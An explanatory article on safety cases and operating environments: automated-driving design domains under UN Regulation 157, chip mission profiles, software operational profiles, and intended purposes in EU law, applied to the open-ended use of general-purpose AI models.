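# Operational design domains and the open-ended use of general-purpose AI

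## Safety cases and the operating environment they name

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Builders and operators of nuclear plants, military aircraft, railways and offshore oil platforms write them, usually for a regulator or customer who decides whether the system may go into service. Since about 2024, AI companies and government institutes have been trying to write them for AI models.

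An engineer who argues that an automated car is safe does so for stated roads, speeds and weather. The industry calls these conditions the car's operational design domain. A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind ChatGPT, has no such list of conditions, and its developer offers it to almost anyone for almost any purpose. Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about how much this matters and what could replace the missing conditions.

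### Where safety cases come from

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire and the Clapham derailment. High-rise housing is the latest sector to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

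Safety case regimes moved the duty to explain why a system is safe from the regulator to its designers and operators. Under the older approach, a regulator wrote detailed rules, such as construction codes, and an operator who had followed them could claim to be safe. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, notes that the people involved in Piper Alpha and Clapham had some knowledge of safety and some standards, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought the dangers through. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal, and the designers and operators must argue that they have met it.

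Nobody has strong evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches. Habli and colleagues favour them but concede that industries adopt them because the idea looks sound, without robust evidence of their effect. They also acknowledge that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, a danger that reviewers pointed out after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

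### "A given application in a given environment"

Much of the later writing on safety cases borrows its definition from British defence procurement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires a contractor to present a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a product, service or system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Application here means the job it does, not a piece of software. The ministry separately defines the operating environment as all the external conditions, natural and induced, that a system meets at any given moment. Rain would be a natural condition, and vibration from a nearby engine an induced one.

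The ministry also includes the environment when it defines a system as a combination of elements, with defined boundaries, that people use together in a defined operating environment to perform a task or achieve a purpose. Read strictly, this means that something without a defined environment is not a system, so a safety case would have no subject. The glossary may not have been intended to be read that strictly, but the definition does show how basic the assumption of a defined environment is.

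Kelly's own definition has "in a particular context" in the same position, because "Context-free safety is impossible to argue." He invites the reader to try it with a house brick, but doesn't work through the example. A brick in a wall hurts nobody, but the same brick on the edge of a scaffold could fall on someone. A safety case therefore has to open with a section on scope, which states the system's expected lifetime and what the argument includes and excludes. Kelly gives sabotage as an example of a possible exclusion. The British manual for military aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a checklist for the operating context alone.

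Not every definition of a safety case mentions the operating environment. Kelly quotes two older ones from British defence documents that don't. The first, written for ships, lists the kinds of record that a safety case should draw on, such as safety analyses, acceptance tests and audits. The second, for software, requires a reasoned justification that the software meets the safety parts of its written requirements. If the environment was covered at all, it was presumably through those requirements. Kelly claims only that his own version agrees with the majority of the definitions he found, which is probably right.

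### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers start from hazards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines a hazard as a situation that could give rise to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. The Ministry of Defence uses a broader definition, in which an item or an activity can also be a hazard, and damage to property or the natural environment counts as well as injury. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards, in distinguishing a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a hazardous event, which can cause harm.

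There is hardly any disagreement about the definition of risk. Engineers define it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, and *Article 3* of the EU AI Act uses the same definition.

Once engineers have named a hazard in the pump, they look for its causes. Fault tree analysis starts with the hazard and traces it back to the basic faults that could produce it, such as a sticking valve or a failed resistor. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with the known ways each part can fail and works out the effect on the whole machine. Designers then add controls. They may duplicate a part so that no single failure can cause the hazard, or develop the critical software with extra rigour. Some risk usually remains, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable.

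A machine can do harm while working exactly as its makers intended if it is used in the wrong place. Safety engineers assumed for decades that a machine working as intended was safe, but automation has weakened that assumption. The Ministry of Defence warns contractors that a normal function that contributes to no hazard in one setting can lead to hazardous behaviour when the equipment is moved to a new environment. The ministry also counts a change in the operating environment as a possible source of counter-evidence, its term for evidence that could refute a safety claim. Contractors who support equipment in service must collect data on how and where people use it, and check whether practice still matches the assumptions in the safety case.

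### One robot, two workplaces

McDermid and colleagues illustrate the point with a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to work in close contact with frail people who move unpredictably. The important controls there are a limit on the force the robot can apply when it touches someone and high confidence in the software that governs its movements.

In a factory, the people at risk from the same robot are likely to be maintenance staff. The most important control may well be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone starts work on it, and to switch it back on from a safe distance.

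The same robot poses different hazards in a factory and a care home, and needs different controls, because the people near it and what they are doing differ. An engineer could write a thorough safety case for the factory, including the shutdown procedure, without considering how hard the robot may grip an elderly resident's arm. That safety case would be of very little use to the care home. McDermid and colleagues offer this as an illustration and report no trials of such a robot, but the reasoning follows from the definition of risk and does not depend on data, since both the probability and the severity of harm depend on who is present.

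In defence, the officials who buy a piece of equipment may rely on one safety case. Those who later operate it assess safety again for their own circumstances, using a separate operating safety case where these differ from the circumstances the first one covers.

Engineers sometimes have to assess a part before they know where it will be used. The car industry standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues found this kind of assessment hard in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for electric vehicles, which a manufacturer might fit at every wheel, at each front wheel with a single motor on the rear axle, or only at the rear, with one motor or two. Anyone who assesses the motor alone has to work through every arrangement, and even with only a handful of them, this is more complex than assessing one actual car.

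The Ministry of Defence handles the problem differently. A contractor that does not know enough to judge the risk to life hands over a summary of safety information, including the assumptions made and the limits on safe use. Whoever builds the contractor's part into a larger system then continues the analysis.

### Models, systems and who is responsible for which

An AI model is a large body of numbers produced by training, together with the program that applies them to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a paragraph. Most people could not use a model on its own. A system is the model plus whatever makes it usable. Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI*, a New Zealand government fact sheet, lists hardware, software and a user interface as the additional parts, and Habli and colleagues would add the people who operate the system. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*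 states that the law should keep the notions of model and system distinct.

The application is what the system is used for. McDermid and colleagues mention large language models (models trained on huge amounts of text) that a company trains further to calculate voyage plans for ships without crews. The language model becomes part of a system when it is joined to charts, software and a screen on shore. The application is planning passages for a particular kind of vessel in particular waters, and it determines which authority has to look at it. In Britain that would be the Maritime and Coastguard Agency.

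Such a product involves a developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, which uses it in a product or service, as the voyage-planning company does. One firm can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT.

European law draws the line slightly differently. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The voyage-planning company is therefore a provider, the shipping line that uses its software is the deployer, and a sailor who asks a chatbot about the tides on a day off is neither. Researchers who write about the most advanced models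 add to the confusion because they often use "deployment" to mean a developer's release of a model to users.

### What makes a model general-purpose

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth. Such a model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its supplier places it on the market. Other firms can build it into a variety of systems and applications. The Act describes training on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns without human labels, as typical but not required. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

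Habli and colleagues describe the same thing from the maker's side, treating a general-purpose model as one whose makers did not explicitly consider the final system it would be used in. The electric motor is a close parallel, although its makers could count on it being used to turn a wheel.

ChatGPT shows how wide the range of uses is. Users type into an empty text box, and OpenAI does not ask them to declare their purpose. One person pastes in a tenancy agreement and asks what a clause means, while others want a computer program fixed, a poem for a retirement party, an explanation of a blood test, or a week of lesson plans for nine-year-olds. A mistake in the poem would do little harm, but a mistake about the blood test could do a good deal, depending on who reads it and whether they go on to see a doctor.

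Some writers on AI safety have kept the form of the safety case but broadened the idea of context. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a safety case as having objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope, which sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. They say in a footnote that a safety case for a frontier model need not be restricted to a specific use. They take the context to be mainly who can access the model and how, and expect it will often be a general release in which many people use the system in open-ended ways.

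The sample scope from Buhl and colleagues gives the size of the model (a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), the amount of computing used to train it, and the fact that anyone with a free account may use it. It also says that an AI monitor flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to staff, and that the developer must write a new safety case once later improvements to the model have used up a stated margin. Buhl and colleagues list assumptions about how people will use the system among the things that belong in a scope, but their sample names no task and no place. They offer it only as an illustration and do not claim that a safety case built on it would be sound.

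Anyone writing a safety case must therefore first specify what the system will be used for and where. The maker of the robot can do this once a care home or factory places an order, and the voyage-planning company can do it for its ships. The developer of a general-purpose model supplies it without specifying a use or environment, and much of the model's commercial value comes from customers being able to choose thousands of different ones. It remains to be asked whether a developer can still show that such a model is safe, and what could replace a stated application and environment if they are too much to ask for.

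## The operational design domain in automated driving

Much of the car industry uses the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) in J3016, a standard published by the vehicle engineering organization SAE International. J3016 defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of that system, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, as well as kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent. The list is open, so a manufacturer can add its own conditions.

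An ODD describes the conditions that a car's makers designed its automated driving system to handle. The car may still drive badly within the ODD or well outside it.

J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation, so no ODD applies. Levels 1 to 4 range from driver assistance to full self-driving within a predefined environment. At Level 5 the ODD is unlimited. Of all road vehicles, a Level 5 car would be the most like a general-purpose AI model, but its only task would still be driving.

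### How engineers write one down

Engineers can take their vocabulary from two standards, PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution published in 2020, and the international standard ISO 34503, which followed in 2023. Both sort operating conditions under three headings. Scenery covers fixed features such as road type, lanes and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather and light. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the automated car itself. Each heading includes parameters, such as lane width or rainfall, that test engineers can vary to build driving scenarios.

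A manufacturer using these headings might include daylight driving on motorways at up to 100 km/h, in rain up to a stated intensity, and exclude roadworks.

Manufacturers' public descriptions are much looser. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum examined the descriptions of ten driving features sold by comma.ai, GMC and Tesla. Most listed what the ODD excludes but little of what it includes. GMC excluded rain, while comma.ai excluded only heavy rain. Tesla excluded heavy rain for some features and rain for another, without defining the difference. Several descriptions excluded "sharp" curves, although road curvature can be measured. The companies wrote these descriptions for customers, and their engineers may well work from more exact ones.

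### The domain on paper and the conditions on the road

The actual operating conditions are whatever the car encounters. The ODD stays the same until somebody revises it, but the actual conditions can change within a minute. A car designed for dry motorways leaves its ODD when it starts to rain, even though it is still on the same motorway.

The meaning of an accident therefore depends on whether the car was inside its ODD. If it crashes because it misread a lane marking on a dry motorway, it has failed inside its ODD, and the crash counts against the claim that it is safe there. If it crashes because it lost the markings in a snowstorm, it was outside its ODD, and investigators should ask why it was still driving itself.

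Hildebrandt and colleagues studied how failures relate to the ODD in openpilot, comma.ai's driving software. They ran 4.6 million video frames through three versions of its steering function and treated a disagreement of more than 45 degrees in the steering angle as a sign that at least one version had failed. They counted agreement to within one degree as a pass. From each of three sets of video, they drew 250 failing and 250 passing images and judged by eye whether each image met the 11 conditions in openpilot's ODD.

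In the two sets from comma.ai, 31% and 26% of the failing images showed conditions inside the ODD, compared with 76% and 89% of the passing images. The written boundary partly separated easy images from hard ones, but many failures still occurred inside it. The failures were disagreements between software versions, possibly caused by an old version, and none involved a crash. The percentages don't give the failure rate inside the ODD, because Hildebrandt and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of passing and failing images.

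The images inside the ODD included one of a hiking trail and one of a drive-through restaurant, because nothing on comma.ai's list excluded them. A domain defined by a list of exclusions includes every situation that its developers did not think of.

### A drive under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the terms on which countries approve automated lane keeping systems. While on, such a system keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed for long periods without driver input, and the driver can use the car's built-in screen for something else. The figures here come from the version in force since January 2023. Judging by the summaries in *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the four supplements that the UN adopted up to June 2025 did not change them.

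When a driver on a motorway presses the button, the system may switch on only if the road bans pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates the two directions of traffic. The driver must be in the seat, belted and alert, and the car must have detected at least two signs of alertness, such as blinking or head movements, in the last 30 seconds. The car must also have passed its own self-check, its event recorder must be working, and the weather and the road must be suitable. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system must normally immediately ask the driver to take over.

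The system's speed limit is 130 km/h, and the manufacturer declares a top speed within that limit based on how far ahead the sensors can reliably recognise something. A system that goes up to 60 km/h needs a range of at least 46 metres, and one that goes up to 130 km/h needs 150 metres. The regulation bases these distances on braking at 5 metres per second squared. A car doing 130 km/h takes about 130 metres to stop at that rate, so the required range leaves roughly 20 metres, or half a second, to react. Above 60 km/h, the system must also be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe place to stop. When fog or heavy rain shortens the sensors' range, the system must compensate, for example by slowing down, handing back control or refusing to switch on.

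The United Nations text calls the request to the driver a "transition demand". It combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration and must become more insistent within four seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request started, unless it has a severe fault. It slows down with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the safest place it can reach. It may not move off again without the driver, who must restart the engine before the system will switch back on.

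At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and then needs about another 160 metres to stop. If the car holds its speed, the request to take over must start at least half a kilometre before something known in advance, such as the driver's exit, so that the car can stop before it gets there. But the sensors may not detect a load that has fallen off a truck until it is 150 metres away, and the car would reach it in about four seconds. Few drivers could look up from a film and take over in that time, so the regulation requires the system to be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself, at any speed up to the maximum that current conditions allow.

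The regulation also covers events that its choice of roads is supposed to rule out. Pedestrians are banned from these roads, yet the system must avoid hitting one who walks out in plain view when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h. It must also have a strategy for a vehicle coming the wrong way down its lane. The drafters evidently expected actual conditions to fall outside the domain occasionally.

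### Five functions of a domain

The domain in Regulation 157 has five functions. The list is this reference's own and does not come from a standard.

1. It bounds the hazard analysis. The manufacturer must analyse what could go wrong within the declared ODD, and show that the car poses no more risk there than a manual car with a competent and careful driver. That comparison needs a stated kind of road, because human drivers do not crash equally often on motorways and in towns.
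2. It defines what to test. An annex to the regulation describes three critical situations, in which another car cuts in, leaves the lane suddenly or brakes hard. One of its models of a careful human driver allows 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds more before braking starts, and a system should avoid the crashes that such a driver could avoid. Nobody has to test it at a village crossroads.
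3. It lets the system check that it is inside. The car can sense most of the conditions for switching on, and it can refuse if they don't hold. The checks extend to the sensors themselves. After the car starts, for example, they should have picked up at least one object at the full distance that the manufacturer declared.
4. It fixes what happens at the edge. The manufacturer has to list in advance the types of situation that will trigger a request to the driver, and the regulation sets what follows if nobody responds.
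5. It divides responsibility. The system drives inside the domain and the driver takes over outside it. A recorder logs when the system switches on and off and when it asks the driver to take over, with the reason and a time accurate to one second, so that investigators can work out who was in control. The rules on what a driver may do in the meantime remain a matter for each country.

A description can serve some of these functions but not others. Customers can use the list comma.ai gives them to learn when to take care, but a test engineer cannot use it to determine what counts as a sharp curve. The rules for the edge of the domain also require someone to hand over to and a state that is safer than carrying on, neither of which a domain supplies by itself. For a lane keeping system, these are the driver and a stationary car.

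### Difficulties in defining the domain

Practitioners find this work hard. For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people involved in automated driving. Seven worked for suppliers to carmakers, four for carmakers, one for a research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration.

All 13 interviewees agreed with the SAE definition, and all complained that there was no standard format for an ODD. Most also thought the definition incomplete, mainly because it leaves out the state of the vehicle's own sensors. They disagreed on whether to start with the use or the ODD. One worked out the ODD from a use for the system, while another started with an ODD, looked for uses that fitted, and then adjusted both until they matched.

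The wording also caused trouble, since nobody had settled what "good weather conditions" meant. Carmakers, and sometimes teams within one carmaker, defined ODDs differently, which confused their parts suppliers. Engineers made assumptions about the surroundings without recording them as assumptions. Heyn and colleagues also report that there was no good practice for determining whether a system was still within its intended context, which is a direct problem for the third function above. Because developers were unsure of the real context, they tended to begin with too narrow an ODD and widen it in small steps, which takes time but errs on the safe side.

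The study is small and centres on one supplier, so it can't show how common these problems are. ISO 34503, published a year later, partly addresses the complaint about vocabulary. It can't resolve a harder complaint, that no method exists for showing that an ODD is complete, because a list of conditions, however long, doesn't by itself show that nothing is missing.

Most of the interviewees also wanted a description of conditions beyond the ODD in which a system works less well but still safely. Regulation 157 separately defines something similar, a "boundary of functional operation". This is the set of physical limits within which the system can drive, including while it asks the driver to take over and while it brings the car to a stop.

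### The domain that a learned component acquires

A neural network that recognises objects in camera images gets its limits from its training data, and these limits may not match the ones its designers wrote down, however carefully they worded them. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that engineers who rely too heavily on the written limits will miss hazards and gain false confidence.

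They contrast the network with an ordinary physical part, which engineers can build to work within a certain temperature range and fit with a simple sensor that detects when it gets too hot. A network processes arrays of numbers, and its errors need not occur in conditions that people find difficult, such as fog or rain. In one example, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. An ODD that specified dry weather and good light would not have prevented that error. They also cite the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An automated test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle, after its software had repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost track of her path.

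Ryan and McDermid think that more test cases and training data will at best fill a few of the gaps. They propose that engineers use the human description to design the component, then probe the trained component to find out where it actually works. Any mismatch between the description and what they find would go into the safety analysis. Engineers would retrain the component only if a mismatch was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it. They would also have to keep checking, since each round of training can change where the component works.

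This is a two-page position paper with no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. The openpilot results do fit their diagnosis, since more than a quarter of the failing images in comma.ai's own data were inside the written ODD.

If this argument is right, testing and self-checking are weakened most. Passing tests drawn from the human description proves less than it appears to, and a car can confirm that it is on a dry motorway without confirming that its network can cope with what the camera is showing. The hazard analysis would gain some new causes of failure, but it would still start from who is on the road and how the car could hurt them. A driver and a manufacturer also need a boundary they both understand in order to divide responsibility, and they could hardly use one made of arrays of numbers.

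Their own method also needs the written ODD. A weakness in the network is a safety problem only if somebody intends to use the car in conditions where the weakness matters, and people record that intention in the ODD. So the argument is a good reason to distrust an ODD as evidence of what a car can do, but not a reason to do without one.

### Widening a domain

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the original regulation, in force from January 2021, covered lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, and the January 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h. In the meeting records that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the Swiss expert called an increase to 130 km/h counterproductive because Switzerland was reviewing its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. Experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals either.

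The UN more than doubled the system's maximum speed but still confined it to roads with separated traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. To address the dangers of higher speed, it also required faster systems to have a longer sensor range and be able to change lanes before stopping.

In June 2025 the UN's fourth supplement limited ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. The 2023 text had let a system assume that a car too far behind for its sensors to detect was doing no more than 160 km/h. Cars can go faster than that on German motorways without a speed limit, which may be why the UN made the change.

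A much larger widening came on 24 June 2026, when the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted an international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the regulation covers uses from highways to city streets. Regulators could not write a speed table and a list of permitted roads for all of these uses. In a March report to the forum, carried by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

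The manufacturer still has to state a domain. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft requires the description to cover geographic limits, types and conditions of road, speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. These are close to the three headings of PAS 1883. Under Regulation 157, the UN fixes the outer boundary and each manufacturer declares an ODD within it. The new rules, at least in draft, leave more of the boundary to the manufacturer, who has to justify it.

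The safety standard is much the same as before. UN News (2026) reports that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting their vehicles' performance on the road. This monitoring matters more when there are fewer fixed tests. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules but regards them as a beginning and expects operational experience to be the true test.

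Lane keeping may move to the new regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) records a plan to exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it already has approval under the new regulation. Its manufacturer would then no longer have to follow the ten-second wait and the table of sensor ranges, but would have to justify the figures it used instead in a safety case for its declared domain.

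## Mission profiles, operational profiles and intended purposes

Most products have no operational design domain (ODD), but engineers and lawmakers still limit what their makers are responsible for. Chip makers do this with a mission profile, software testers with an operational profile, and sellers of medical devices with an intended purpose. Each overlaps only partly with an ODD in what it covers.

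### Mission profiles

A mission profile lists the loads, environments and durations that engineers expect a product to meet over its life. The *Handbook for Robustness Validation of Semiconductor Devices in Automotive Applications* (2015), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, explains how to write one for car electronics. The profile begins when the chip leaves the production line, so it includes transport, storage and assembly as well as driving.

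ZVEI's example is a car that lasts 15 years, or 131,400 hours, and covers 600,000 km. Its engine runs for only 12,000 of those hours. For another 3,000 hours the engine is off but a system such as the radio is on, and for the rest the car is not in use. The engine starts 50,000 times, or more than 300,000 times if the car has a start-stop system. Engineers translate these figures into temperatures, voltages and vibration for each part.

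Heat is a large part of the calculation because chips age faster when hot. The processor in Microchip's *Automotive Device Lifetime Estimates* has to run for 20,000 hours, divided among six temperatures. Microchip's tests support 16,866 hours at full speed at 105 °C but only 5,733 hours at 125 °C, so an hour at 125 °C ages the chip about as much as three hours at 105 °C. The last column below extends this relationship to the other temperatures using the Arrhenius equation, the usual formula for how heat speeds up wear.

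| Chip temperature | Share of time | Hours | Equivalent hours at 125 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 °C | 6% | 1,200 | 0 |
| 70 °C | 25% | 5,000 | 190 |
| 85 °C | 25% | 5,000 | 510 |
| 100 °C | 25% | 5,000 | 1,270 |
| 115 °C | 14% | 2,800 | 1,660 |
| 125 °C | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100% | 20,000 | 4,630 |

The total is below 5,733 hours, so the tests cover this use of the chip. If a carmaker mounts the same chip closer to the engine, and the 2,800 hours at 115 °C become hours at 125 °C, the total rises to about 5,770 hours. That is just over the limit, although the chip is unchanged and runs for no longer. The chip might well survive, but the tests no longer show that it will. Microchip's *Automotive Device Mission Profile Example* tells customers to review the mission profile when this happens.

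Electric cars are a real example of this. A microcontroller in an on-board charger runs both while the car is driving and while it is plugged in. *Chip Scale Review* (2020), a trade magazine, puts its total operating time at 40,000 hours, compared with a typical 10,000 hours for engine control in a combustion car. Engineers would have to test the chip for about 1,520 hours at 175 °C to cover that, well beyond the industry's standard requirement. ZVEI's *Fact Sheet Compendium* (2012) warns that chips can pass the standard test without a single failure and still wear out on the road if the loads there are higher than in the test.

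A mission profile adds up loads over a lifetime, whereas an ODD describes the conditions at one moment. A car that leaves its ODD in a rainstorm is back inside it when the road dries. A chip's operating hours only accumulate, and it can use up its tested life without ever exceeding its maximum temperature. Engineers use the profile to decide which kinds of wear to analyse and how long to test, but it usually provides no way to detect that a chip has run past its tested life and no procedure to follow if it has.

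When a chip goes on general sale, its maker doesn't know who will buy it. ZVEI expects the supplier to assume a profile from its knowledge of the market, write it down and pass it on to buyers. Any new use of the chip then requires a new evaluation. ZVEI also warns that engineers who lack information tend to assume the worst case, which makes the part unnecessarily expensive. They can at least identify the worst case for a chip, because heat, voltage and vibration each have a high end, but the worst case is much less clear for a product that answers questions.

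### Operational profiles

Software does not wear out, but it fails more often in some uses than in others. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a way to measure this using an operational profile, which lists the operations that users perform and the probability of each.

The idea is older than the article. Musa and Ackerman (1989) note in *Quantifying Software Validation* that any serious program can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test, and that changing a single bit may determine whether it succeeds or fails. Testers therefore draw test cases at random, in proportion to expected use, and make a statistical claim, such as a probability of at least 0.995 that the program will run for 1,000 hours of processor time without failing. The claim holds only for the mix of inputs they drew from.

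*How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives a full profile for Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Voice calls make up 74% of its operations, faxes 15%, and subscribers entering phone numbers 10%. The remaining 1% is housekeeping, such as adding subscribers and checking the database. The table below uses these shares, but the failure rates are invented for illustration. In the second mix, the service has signed up many offices that send faxes.

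| Operation | Failures per million operations of this kind | Musa's mix | Failures contributed | Fax-heavy mix | Failures contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call | 2 | 74% | 1.48 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Fax | 10 | 15% | 1.50 | 45% | 4.50 |
| Number entry | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Housekeeping | 50 | 1% | 0.50 | 1% | 0.50 |
| All operations | | 100% | 3.98 | 100% | 6.38 |

Each contribution is the failure rate multiplied by the share, and the sum is the failure rate of the whole service. That rate is 60% higher with the second mix, although the code is the same. Musa defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. If failures arrive at random, the chance of completing 100,000 operations without a failure falls from 67% to 53%. Musa's target for Fone Follower was four failures per million calls. If that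 target is applied to all operations, the service meets it only with the first mix.

Musa and Ackerman state formally that a finished program's failure rate stays constant only if both the program and its operational profile stay the same. They also use the profile to decide whether a customer should accept a supplier's software. The two sides agree on a profile, run tests drawn from it at random, and compare the time between failures with the target. A profile can therefore divide responsibility between supplier and customer, as an ODD does between driver and manufacturer.

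In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article for testers, Musa suggests taking an operational profile's probabilities from earlier releases, similar products or the business case for a new product, and estimating them if nothing better exists. He thinks even a profile with errors is far better than none. He was also selling a course on the method, and the article doesn't show how large an error a tester can tolerate.

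An operational profile is weak on safety because it records how often an operation occurs, not how much harm its failure could do. In Fone Follower, recovery from a hardware failure makes up about one in a million operations. A tester who allocated 500 test cases strictly by frequency of use would give it none, even though a failure there could cut off every subscriber. Musa deals with this by weighting critical operations more heavily, but the judgement about what is critical comes from outside the profile. An ODD, by contrast, can permit driving at night without recording whether the car does so once a year or every evening.

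Engineers can also write profiles for general tools if they have a fixed set of commands. A teaching example from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) covers a word processor with eight operations, from inserting text 1,000 times a session to upgrading the software every six months. The list can leave out the content of the documents because a love letter and a tenancy agreement put much the same demands on the program. With a chatbot, the content matters, so a useful profile would have to list the subjects and tasks people bring to it. Companies have only recently begun to measure these.

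### Intended purposes

Product law mostly relies on the supplier to state what a product is for. The European Union's medical device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional and sales materials, and in its clinical evaluation.

That statement can determine whether the regulation applies. According to a European Commission (2025) proposal on the rules, a product counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A camping torch, for example, would probably become a medical device if its manufacturer sold it for examining patients' throats.

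The definition of intended purpose covers both labels and advertisements, so a manufacturer can't limit it by printing a narrow purpose on the label while advertising a wider one. The European Union also bans claims that mislead users or patients about what a device is for. Under normal conditions of use, the device must be suitable for its intended purpose, and any remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits.

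The EU AI Act's definition of intended purpose is close to the medical one. It covers the use for which the provider intends an AI system, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The medical definition has no such phrase about context, which brings the Act's version closer to an ODD. But the Act's definition applies to AI systems, and for a model on its own the Act uses the much looser idea of generality.

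The EU AI Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Suppose that a company sells software that drafts replies to patients' emails for a doctor to check. A doctor with 80 emails waiting will sometimes press send without reading the draft. The company didn't intend this, but it could reasonably have foreseen it. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended purpose they have specified.

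An intended purpose limits the scope of the hazard analysis, determines what the manufacturer should test, and divides responsibility well. But stating it in a manual provides no way to detect use outside that purpose, and regulators usually find out afterwards, from complaints or accidents.

A company using an AI system can also change its intended purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to use Copilot, its AI assistant, to filter job applications, but someone in a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties, so the company might acquire them without noticing. A lawyer at William Fry calls this a potential "massive time bomb". The example leaves open whether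 one employee's misuse would be enough to make the company a provider.

### Off-label prescribing

Doctors lawfully prescribe medicines outside their stated purpose every day. A regulator approves a medicine for particular conditions, patients and doses, which the label lists. Most countries let doctors prescribe it outside those limits, which is called off-label use. American doctors often prescribe the antidepressant amitriptyline for nerve pain, although its US label covers only depression. Off-label prescribing is especially common for children, because companies have tested many medicines only on adults.

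The manufacturer generally may not promote a medicine for an off-label use, and the doctor takes on much of the responsibility. In Britain, the General Medical Council expects a doctor who prescribes off-label to be satisfied that there is enough evidence or experience to support it, to oversee the patient's care and to keep a clear record.

Off-label prescribing works tolerably well for reasons that don't carry over to every product. The approval trials have already shown a good deal about the drug, including its usual side effects and dangerous doses. The doctor has years of training, has one particular patient to think about, can stop the treatment, and can lose the right to practise. Even so, a responsible professional only partly makes up for the missing analysis, and off-label use sometimes goes badly wrong. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that the newer antipsychotic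 drugs, which many doctors were prescribing off-label to calm elderly people with dementia, raised these patients' risk of death.

Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test is also using a product for a purpose its supplier may never have assessed. The exchange may not involve anyone with medical training.

### The knife, the spreadsheet and the personal computer

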